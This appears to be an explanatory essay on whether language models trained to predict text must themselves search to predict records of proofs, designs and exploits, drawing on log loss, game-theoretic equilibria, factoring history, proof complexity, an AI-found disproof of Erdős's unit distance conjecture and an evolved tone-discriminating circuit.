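# Predicting what a search will find: new proofs, designs and exploits

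## What it means to predict the record of a search

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Some of that text reports findings that people or machines reached only after long work, sometimes years of it, such as a mathematical proof, a new drug or a security flaw in a program. A finding may fill only a few lines, and during training the model has a fraction of a second to assign a probability to each word of it. It is an open question in the theory of AI whether a system can become good at this without doing some of the searching itself. The answer matters for understanding what kind of system such training produces.

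### Next-token training and log loss

Training text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start out random. Given the opening of a real passage, the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token more probability. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. This first stage of training is called *pretraining*, and the question about prediction arises here. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. One of these techniques is reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing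 the frontier*, explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code in this stage, among other things.

*Log loss* is the penalty for a poor prediction. A model that gave probability p to the token that actually came next pays log2(1/p) bits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain it. The model sees the first three words, and all that counts is the probability it had put on "chocolate". If that was 1/8, the cost is log2(8), or 3 bits. A probability of 1/2 would have cost 1 bit, and one in a thousand about 10. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. (Raschka takes natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

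Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, points out that log2(1/p) is also the fewest bits needed to store the token if the reader has the same model, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Greene tested this with Qwen3, a family of fairly small open models, on news articles published a year after the models' release. Not counting the model's own size, the largest version he used needed 0.60 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.03 for the standard compression program gzip. The same model needed 1.87 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely private language, so the loss depends on the text as much as on the model. In some texts, the next line follows strictly from the lines before it, but deriving it takes a very long computation.

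Much of what people write down comes from outside their own heads. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare collecting training text to a camera, because events in the world leave traces on the internet and the model has to predict those traces. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a medical report that breaks off just before the result of a blood ammonia test. The model has to predict the result, which the doctor only had to copy down. It gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and the next word is "normal". The model's loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if the word had been "elevated".

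A blood test takes about an hour, but other lines take far more work to produce. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on September 3, 2026, that Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the 270-digit RSA-896 using the company's Claude model and idle processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the achievement as one of coordinating computing capacity, with no new algorithm. Yet the result is only three numbers, the product and its two factors. A model training on a page that lists them in that order processes the product first, then has to assign probabilities to the digits of the factors.

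### Searchers, records and checkers

A *search* is a process that tries, builds or rules out candidates until one meets a goal. For example, a person might search for the combination of a four-dial bicycle lock by turning the dials upward from 0000 until it opens. Whatever runs the search is an *optimizer*, in this case the person. A *record* is text or data that reports what a search found, such as a notebook in which the person crossed out the combinations that failed and circled the one that worked. An *outcome-only record* gives the finding without the attempts that led to it, like a slip of paper with only 4071 on it. Published proofs are often outcome-only records, as is much finished software.

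A *checker* is a procedure for testing whether a candidate meets the goal, and it usually takes far less work than finding one that does. You check a combination for the lock by setting the dials and tugging, and you check a number's proposed factors by multiplying them.

A *predictor* assigns probabilities to what comes next in a record. A friend who bets on the four digits before turning the slip over is a predictor, and with no information about them will have a total log loss of log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. A *solver* outputs something that meets the goal, whether or not it matches any record. A bicycle thief who gets the lock open is a solver. The same guess can succeed for a solver and fail for a predictor. Suppose the slip reads 4071, but the lock is badly made and opens at 4072 as well. A thief who tries 4072 gets the bicycle, but a friend who put nearly all the probability on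 4072 has a large log loss. The friend can also use information that has nothing to do with the lock, such as the owner's birthday.

### Why the writer's ability is no ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued against the belief that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) One commenter on the post had heard this belief from skilled engineers at Google, who reasoned that the internet is only as intelligent as humans are.

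Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Whoever made the list could have picked the two primes first and multiplied them, which a computer does in an instant. A predictor is given only the product and must put probability on the correct factors. For large primes, no publicly known method finds those factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Newsroom America notes that a fast method, Shor's algorithm, exists for a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet built; rumors in late November 2026 that an AI laboratory had found a breakthrough in factoring remained unconfirmed.

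His other example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is meant to be infeasible. In a list of hashes, each followed by its original text (the *plaintext*), the writer computed each hash from the plaintext, but a reader would have to crack the hash to predict the plaintext from it alone. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no law that "a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the generator".

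Both examples are hard to predict mainly because of the order of their items. If the primes came first and the product last, a predictor would only need to multiply. Tom Shlomi made the general point in the comments that someone who predicts the steps of a computation in the order they happened doesn't have to do anything harder than the computation itself, but that texts often give an outcome before the details of how it came about. A theorem printed above its proof resembles the line of primes because the reader gets the goal and then the finding, with the attempts left out.

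Yudkowsky also gives cases closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story may report something that no human would have been smart enough to foresee. People spend hours or days on writing that a model must predict on the fly, in what he estimated was about 200 serial steps for GPT-4. A person makes a mistake without effort, but someone else would need to know that person very well to predict it. He draws the stronger conclusion that the task developers train GPTs on is harder than being an actual human, and calls this a "naked mathematical truth".

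The list of primes is enough to support the weaker conclusion, that a writer's ability doesn't limit how hard the text is to predict, because its lines are easy to write and hard to predict. It doesn't show that any particular model will learn to predict such lines. Yudkowsky says that GPT will not do so for primes of significant size. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise says on that page that it is unknown whether language models can learn enough to automate science, and claims only that human training text is not a fundamental barrier.

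### What the loss function leaves open

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, granted the main point in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that it is best to think of GPT as a predictor and to expect it to think in ways very unlike humans and, in the limit, to become much smarter than they are. But he added that the loss function alone does not determine whether the model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting what a human would say.

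Christiano's example is a news story whose ending the model has not seen. One can ask the model for the ending directly, or ask it to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about how the story will end. If the second method gives better forecasts, then a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans take, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since the model has a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that humans lack. Similarly, a model could predict a proof by working it out to determine what the mathematician must have written, or by reproducing, one after another, the moves it has picked up from mathematicians. He agreed that in the limit a model would have almost no use for copying, but he expected AI to transform the world well before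 that limit, so how a given model predicts is an empirical question.

He also objected to calling the task hard. In his example, a rock paper scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can win a third of the time just by guessing. This seems right, and it counts against the "naked mathematical truth" more than against the list of primes. Log loss works the same way. A model can spread its probability evenly over the digits of the factors, incur the full loss on them, and still do very well on average, because such lines are rare. Jan Kulveit made a related point in the thread. He observed that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that the difficulty of doing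 so reveals little about people. In his view, what matters is how a system with limited resources divides them among the things it could predict.

Christiano also doubted a comparison in Yudkowsky's post with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. Yudkowsky held that predicting a particular text is harder than producing a realistic one. This is true when the task is to produce a whole line of the list, because the generator can choose the primes first and then multiply them. But if the generator has to complete a line that already begins with a product, a discriminator that can multiply will reject everything except the true factors. Christiano thought this version of the GAN task was even harder than prediction, since a predictor can at least hedge by spreading probability over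 several answers.

The recent measurements of loss do not settle his question either. OpenAI has published figures for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The newer models are clearly much better at predicting finished code, but we cannot tell from a single average how they do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Hubinger and colleagues list what a trained language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and an agent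 that tries to minimize its own loss. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also distinguishes the task from the system that performs it.

Suppose that proofs, designs and exploits, like the factors of a large number, can't be read off from a short statement of what they must achieve. We can then ask whether a predictor that does well on records of such findings must run a search of its own, and whether a predictor that searches is therefore goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring things about. A yes to either question doesn't settle the other. A car's route planner searches through roads, for example, but we don't think it wants to reach the destination. Whether prediction requires search depends on how much computation the finding takes and what clues in the record would reduce it. If the predictor does search, what the search is for and what the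 system does with the result determine whether it has goals.

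## Conditions that give the outcome and conditions that only check it

People can sometimes predict the result of an optimization without repeating any of it. Economists do this for prices and biologists for the ratio of sons to daughters. They start from an *equilibrium condition*, a statement that holds where an optimizing process settles, such as "no one gains by changing what they do". If they can solve the condition, they don't need to know the steps the process took.

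### Two firms and one price

A standard example is the model of two competing firms that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, with sellers of spring water in mind. Both firms sell the same product, and they choose their quantities, q1 and q2, without colluding. The price falls as total output rises. In this example, it is 100 − (q1 + q2), and each unit costs 10 to make.

Firm 1 earns the price minus the cost on every unit, so its profit is q1 × (90 − q1 − q2). For any given q2, this profit is zero at q1 = 0 and at q1 = 90 − q2, and it peaks halfway between. Firm 1's *best response* is therefore q1 = (90 − q2)/2. By the same reasoning, firm 2's best response is q2 = (90 − q1)/2. At equilibrium both equations hold. Substituting the second into the first gives q1 = 22.5 + q1/4, so q1 = 30. Then q2 is also 30, the price is 40, and each firm makes a profit of 900. If one firm alone switched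 to 29 or 31 units, its profit would fall to 899.

Now suppose the firms get there by trial and adjustment. Firm 1 starts alone and produces 45, the best output for a monopolist. Firm 2 enters and produces 22.5, firm 1 cuts back to 33.75, and firm 2 increases to 28.125. Each response is half as far from 30 as the one before. The outputs would also have approached 30 if firm 1 had started at zero. A predictor doesn't need to follow these steps to find the final output. When the price is a − (q1 + q2) and the unit cost is c, each firm produces (a − c)/3, so one subtraction and one division are enough for every market of this form.

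The prediction depends on the assumption that the firms don't collude. If they agreed to produce 22.5 each, the price would be 55 and each would make 1,012.50. Either firm could then raise its profit to about 1,139 by secretly producing 33.75, so the agreement is not an equilibrium of the model. Real firms that compete year after year can punish such cheating, and some keep their agreements.

### Why these predictions work

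Ronald Fisher's 1930 argument about sex ratios has the same form. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren. The genes behind that tendency spread until sons are no longer scarce. Fisher framed the argument in terms of the resources parents use to raise offspring. The process settles where parents put equal total resources into sons and daughters. That means equal numbers if a son and a daughter take the same resources to raise, and half as many sons as daughters if a son takes twice as much. Humans are close to equal numbers, with about 1.05 boys born for every girl. A biologist can predict the ratio without knowing which mutations occurred.

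In currency markets, the condition is that no one can make a riskless profit by trading in a circle, which is a form of *arbitrage*. If a euro is worth 1.20 dollars and a dollar is worth 150 yen, a euro should be worth about 180 yen. If it were worth 185, traders could change euros into yen, then into dollars and back into euros, and make almost 3 percent. Their trades would move the rates until the profit disappeared.

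It helps that these conditions have few solutions. The Cournot equations have exactly one, but the game of chicken has three equilibria. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one equilibrium the first driver swerves, in another the second does, and in the third both choose at random. So we can't tell who will swerve just from knowing that the drivers are in equilibrium.

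The outcome also must not depend on the path taken. In the Cournot market, the firms reach 30 from any starting point. But *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) constructs a simple game whose *local* equilibria, roughly the points where no player gains from a small change, form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. The paper proves that no continuous, deterministic learning process that stays put at all of these points can make the whole set a stable destination from every start. This remains true after small changes to the payoffs. So even knowing all of the game's local equilibria isn't enough to assume that the players will end up at one.

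Finally, someone has to be able to solve the condition without much work. The condition in the Cournot market was so easy to solve that this hardly looked like a requirement.

### The factors of 8051

The condition p × q = 8051, where p and q are whole numbers above 1, is as short as the Cournot equations and also has only one solution, apart from the order of the factors. Anyone can confirm the solution, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. Although rearranging gave q1 for the firms, it doesn't give p here, because there are two unknowns and all we know about them besides their product is that they are whole numbers above 1. The obvious method is trial division, which means dividing 8051 by each prime in turn, starting from 2. It reaches 83 on the 23rd try.

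In a high school contest around 1960, the mathematician Carl Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. As he recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), he felt sure that he could try the possible divisors up to 90 in time, but he doubted that the organizers would set a problem with no cleverer solution. He spent a couple of minutes looking for one and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The cleverer solution is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factors, so 8051 is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

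Fermat had made this into a general method, which subtracts the number from the first square above it and checks whether the remainder is itself a square. If it isn't, the method moves on to the next square. For 8051, the first attempt succeeds because both factors are close to the square root, which is about 89.7. For most numbers they aren't, and the method can be far slower than trial division. For 2041, which is 13 × 157, trial division finds 13 on the sixth try, while Fermat's method starts from 46² and doesn't succeed until 85², the 40th square it tries.

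In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found a way to use the failed attempts. Subtracting 2041 from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51 leaves 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is 50,400², so (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² and 50,400² differ by a multiple of 2041. Each such pair of squares has a good chance of revealing a factor. Here, Euclid's algorithm almost instantly finds that 13 is the largest number that divides both 2041 and the difference between 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 and 50,400. For 2041, Kraitchik's method needs only the squares from 46² to 51².

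Most modern factoring methods grew out of this idea. In 1970, according to Pomerance, people could barely factor hard numbers of 20 digits. By 1990 his quadratic sieve had reached 116 digits, and in 1994 it factored a 129-digit challenge number that a *Scientific American* column had estimated in 1976 to be safe for 40 quadrillion years. Faster computers account for part of this progress, but better mathematics also contributed. In 1996 a newer method, the number field sieve, factored a 130-digit number in about 15 percent of the time the quadratic sieve would have needed. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents and cryptographers, working together, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

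### "No shortcut" means no known shortcut

Nobody can tell from the equation p × q = n how much work it takes to solve. When people say that a problem has no shortcut, they usually mean that nobody has found one. Two such beliefs were shown to be wrong in the autumn of 2026.

*Satisfiability* is the problem of finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Checking a proposed set of values is quick, but the obvious search goes through all 2^n combinations of n variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that even for 3SAT, a restricted version of the problem, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to n. Researchers called this the Exponential Time Hypothesis and built hundreds of results on it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic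 refuted it. The new running time is 2 raised to roughly n × log log n / √(log n). As a fraction of n, this exponent shrinks as n grows, but very slowly. A weaker conjecture from 1990 survives. Under it, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to the formula's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results still hold under this weaker assumption, with only slightly smaller exponents.

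The other belief was about lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had chosen certain highly structured versions as a basis for encryption that even a quantum computer should be unable to break. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that solves these versions in far less than exponential time, though it would be too slow to be practical even if someone had a large quantum computer. The less structured versions apparently remain unbroken. Aaronson had asked in 2022 why the standards didn't use those, since they were less likely to have a clever algorithm that solves them. Extra structure gives an algorithm something to exploit, as with 8051, where the trick works because the two factors happen to be close together.

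No one has proved that finding an answer is, in general, harder than checking one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post about the P versus NP problem on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them, and it remains open. If every such problem does, and the methods are fast in practice, many conditions that we can now use only to check an outcome would let us compute it.

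### Compact characterizations

A *compact characterization* of an outcome is a short description from which the outcome can be computed with little computation. "The outputs at which neither firm gains by changing" is one, because anyone can turn it into two equations and solve them. "The shortest proof of this theorem" is equally short, and with a rule for breaking ties it picks out exactly one text. A machine could find that text by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one, but with 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and few interesting proofs are that short. It is easy to verify that a text is a proof, but showing that no shorter one exists might require ruling out all the shorter strings.

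A description can also be quick to use without being short. With a printed table of the factors of every number up to a million, anyone could look up 8051 in seconds, but the table would fill many volumes. And once someone has factored 8051, "83 and 97" is a very short description that gives the answer without any computation. The idea is therefore useful only when applied to a rule that covers a whole class of cases, including ones nobody has worked out yet.

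Whether a computation is short enough depends on who is doing it and on the methods known at the time. An economist can spend an afternoon on equations that a language model has to deal with in a fraction of a second. A class of problems can also acquire a compact characterization when someone finds a better algorithm.

### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Many equilibrium conditions, unlike those of the Cournot market, aren't compact in this sense. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players may choose at random with suitable probabilities, but his proof gives no efficient way to find it. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) showed that finding one is *PPAD-complete* for games with three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this result to two.

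PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for the same reason that a driver must eventually reach a dead end in a certain kind of street network. The network is vast, all its streets are one-way, and each junction has at most one street in and one street out. A driver who starts at a junction with a street out and none in can never return to a junction already passed, so the drive must end somewhere, though the route may be exponentially long. A problem is in PPAD if we can efficiently translate it into finding such a dead end, and it is PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in the class. Researchers have looked for such a method for decades without success. In a shorter article of the same title, Daskalakis and his coauthors say that the evidence for hardness is a little weaker than for NP-complete problems such as satisfiability. PPAD-complete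 problems could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

The problem stays hard even when a close approximation is enough. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites a result that, even for two players, it is still PPAD-hard when players may fall slightly short of their best response, as long as the allowed shortfall shrinks fast enough as the number of actions grows. Finding market prices can be difficult in the same way. The price of a single good is where its supply and demand curves cross, but when demand for each good depends on the prices of many others, all the prices have to be found together. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) lists finding market equilibria among the problems in PPAD.

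These results all concern the worst case. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, *linear programming*, a standard and efficient technique, finds an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues note that an older algorithm for general two-player games also appears to be efficient in practice. A modest change in the kind of game can make an equilibrium much harder to find. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a trusted device such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no one gains by ignoring it. Linear programming finds these too when the game is a table of payoffs. But *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proves that in *polytope games*, where each player chooses a point in a many-sided region, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

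Daskalakis and colleagues take the hardness of finding an equilibrium as a reason to doubt that markets reach one: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". Hard factoring problems are different, because a page that lists a product and its factors contains the right factors, however the writer found them. If traders can't find an equilibrium, the market report will list whatever prices they reached instead. To predict those prices, a forecaster needs to know how the traders search and where they tend to get stuck. Solving the equilibrium condition would take a lot of computation and give the wrong answer.

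### Limits that leave the design open

Engineers can also predict without searching by working out what no design can do. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that any engine that turns heat into work has a maximum efficiency. In modern terms it is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature of the heat source and Tc that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For a source at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the maximum is 62.5 percent. A more efficient engine could drive an ideal engine in reverse as a refrigerator, and together they would move heat from cold to hot with no outside work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Because the argument covers all heat engines, including steam turbines, car engines and machines that nobody has invented yet, it doesn't help engineers decide the shape of a turbine blade.

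Claude Shannon found a similar limit for communication in 1948. If a line flips 11 percent of the bits at random, no code can reliably carry more than about half a bit of message for each bit sent. Shannon also proved that some codes come as close to this limit as we like, but his proof averaged over codes chosen at random and gave engineers no practical design. Engineers first published a practical design that came close, called turbo codes, in 1993. A well-informed reader in 1950 could have been sure that no later code would beat the limit, and might have guessed that someone would eventually approach it, but could not have described turbo codes without inventing them.

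Such a limit helps a predictor with a few tokens of the record. When a paper on a new engine reports the measured efficiency, the predictor can put almost no probability on values above 62.5 percent. The limit does little to help predict the pages that describe how the engine is built.

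## Why proofs, designs and exploits are hard to infer from their goals

A reader who knows only a theorem knows how its proof must end and which rules each step must follow, but not what the steps are. Elisha Loomis's book *The Pythagorean Proposition* collects more than 350 proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, so a predictor who knows that the next page proves this theorem still has to work out which proof is on it.

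### How long a proof will be

No computable formula can take the number of symbols in a theorem and give an upper limit, however generous, on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by calculating the limit and checking every string of symbols up to that length. If none of them proved the statement, it would have no proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide provability in the standard systems of logic, so any proposed formula must give too low a limit for some theorem.

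The length also depends on the axioms. In the same year, Kurt Gödel announced what logicians now call his speed-up theorem, which compares a system of arithmetic with a suitably stronger one. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length k in the stronger system but a shortest proof longer than f(k) in the weaker one.

An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would contradict themselves. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. It can then be proved from those axioms by checking that no shorter string proves it, but that proof has at least 10^100 symbols. The quick argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, which cannot be proved from them if they are, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.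 Adding their consistency as a new axiom allows a proof of ordinary length.

Whether a statement has a proof becomes decidable once the proof is limited to n symbols, but it can still be hard to decide. A proposed proof is quick to check, and the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a method that was fast relative to n would give a fast method for every problem with quickly checkable answers. We can see why from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some values make a logical formula true. The statement that such values exist has a short proof if and only if it is true, because a proof can list the values and evaluate the formula. A fast test for short proofs would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too. Gödel asked about this in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, where he wrote that if the work grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could replace mathematicians'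 thinking about yes-or-no questions.

These results are all about the worst case, so they don't show that the proof of any particular published theorem was hard to find, and mathematicians don't choose their problems at random. Mathematicians can also rule out whole families of proofs in advance. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that if every computer could consult the same imaginary "oracle", a device that answers certain questions instantly, P would equal NP with some oracles but not with others. An argument that still works whichever oracle is added therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, and many standard arguments about computation are of this kind. A predictor can put very little probability on a correct proof that uses only such arguments, but this hardly helps predict what the proof will contain.

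### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more. When the coordinates are whole numbers, the square of the distance between two points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such a sum in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Counting all signs and orders, a point has 16 neighbors at distance √65, so shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give even more pairs but need a larger grid. The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement. The best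 proven upper limit, n^(4/3) up to a constant factor, dates from 1984.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The company had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, he explains this as roughly one percent more pairs for each doubling of the points.

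Surprisingly, the proof came from algebraic number theory. We can write a grid point as a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the *Gaussian integers*, and they have their own primes. They belong to a *number field*, which is an extension of the ordinary fractions. The field's *degree* is the number of fractions needed to specify each element, here two. Erdős used more and more primes in this one field. The new proof instead uses a fixed, finite set of ordinary primes and an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors.

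The extra factors supply many elements whose absolute value is exactly 1, and adding such an element to a point moves it by one unit. In a field of degree 2f, the elements correspond to points in a space with f complex coordinates. The proof takes the points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which puts them in a plane. There are at most A^f points for some constant A, and the average point has at least B^f partners at distance 1, for some constant B above 1. B^f is a fixed power of A^f, so the gain in the exponent doesn't shrink as the arrangements grow. The proof requires a sequence of fields in which the points don't get too sparse as the degree rises, and mathematicians have known since the 1960s that such sequences exist.

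### Why specialists missed it

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, check and simplify the argument, and each comments on it. Most experts had believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Sawin gives a more technical reason why the counterexample was hard to find. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of another fixed field and let the region grow. This gives Erdős's bound again for every field, so there was no sign that the choice of field mattered and no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea scary because such attempts are hard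 to keep track of and often fail.

The model found its result by searching. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the text it produced while working, and reports that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

Even so, mathematicians could have worked out much of the proof from earlier results. They had used the same kind of sequences to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Others had shown that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, so a counterexample had to depend on something special about ordinary distance, such as the arithmetic of sums of squares. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent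 as long looking for one as the authors spent studying the model's. But without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

Gowers suggests informally measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length in bits of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Experts can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so he adjusts the measure to something like 2^k + t, where t is the time they need once they have the hint. For the unit distance problem, his first two hints are "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". At his request, Sawin supplied a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Sawin thought an expert would probably need more than this. Gowers has a hunch that the full series would be fairly short. He would expect a much longer series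 for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, because it combined several surprising ideas.

The first hint selects one of two options, so it can be written in one bit. Gowers counts it as more than one bit because experts were so confident of the other option. Log loss also reflects this confidence. A predictor that had given the conjecture a 1 in 20 chance of being false would incur a loss of log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, on learning that it was false.

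Even after all the hints, a predictor of the model's actual paper would still have more to predict. The model built its fields in steps of degree 3 and used many primes, whereas the nine authors' simpler version uses steps of degree 2 and a single prime. They don't know why the model chose 3, although one line of its chain of thought mentions possible "nuisances" with 2. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, observes that mathematicians eventually give a key result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The first record of a result also contains whatever detours its finder happened to take, and a predictor has to assign probabilities to those.

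Other proofs are much easier to anticipate. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports on a trial in which four AI systems tried ten research problems whose solutions had not yet been published. Seven problems were solved by at least one system, using models that were public in late May 2026. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the other three tended to be further from anything in the literature, though not necessarily harder. A member of the best-performing team said that for some of these, the systems lacked one unexpected idea that the human solution used. But several models solved problem 2 by adapting an older human proof of a similar result, in places copying its phrases line by line. Someone who knew the older paper could have predicted much of that proof without searching for it.

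### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The goal of a design specifies what a device must do and usually a few limits on its size or cost, but it can determine little about how the device works inside. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that showed this. Thompson wanted a circuit that would output 5 volts when it received one of two tones, 1 or 10 kilohertz, and 0 volts when it received the other. He used a reconfigurable chip, on which software sets what each small cell computes and which neighbors it connects to. The circuit could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, which was configured by 1,800 bits, so there were about 10^542 possible settings. It had no clock, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while the tones had periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these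 conditions.

Thompson used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modeled on natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by the difference in its average output voltage between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from combining strings, with better ones chosen more often, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. Thompson's earlier experiments had only scored whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed because the search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements.

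No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, only some rapid glitches remained, and the last of them disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as possible constant without affecting the output. Only 32 had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which chip designers normally try to exclude.

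Later analysis explained part of the circuit. While the input is high, nothing in the circuit appears to change. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, the output takes the right value for the length of the pulse that just ended. Engineers worked out how two parts of the circuit turn a brief oscillation in a third part into a steady output. They also found that the unconnected cells lie next to wires whose exact delays matter. But they couldn't identify the mechanism that registers the pulse's length, which didn't appear in simulations or in a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was a slow buildup of charge somewhere in the silicon.

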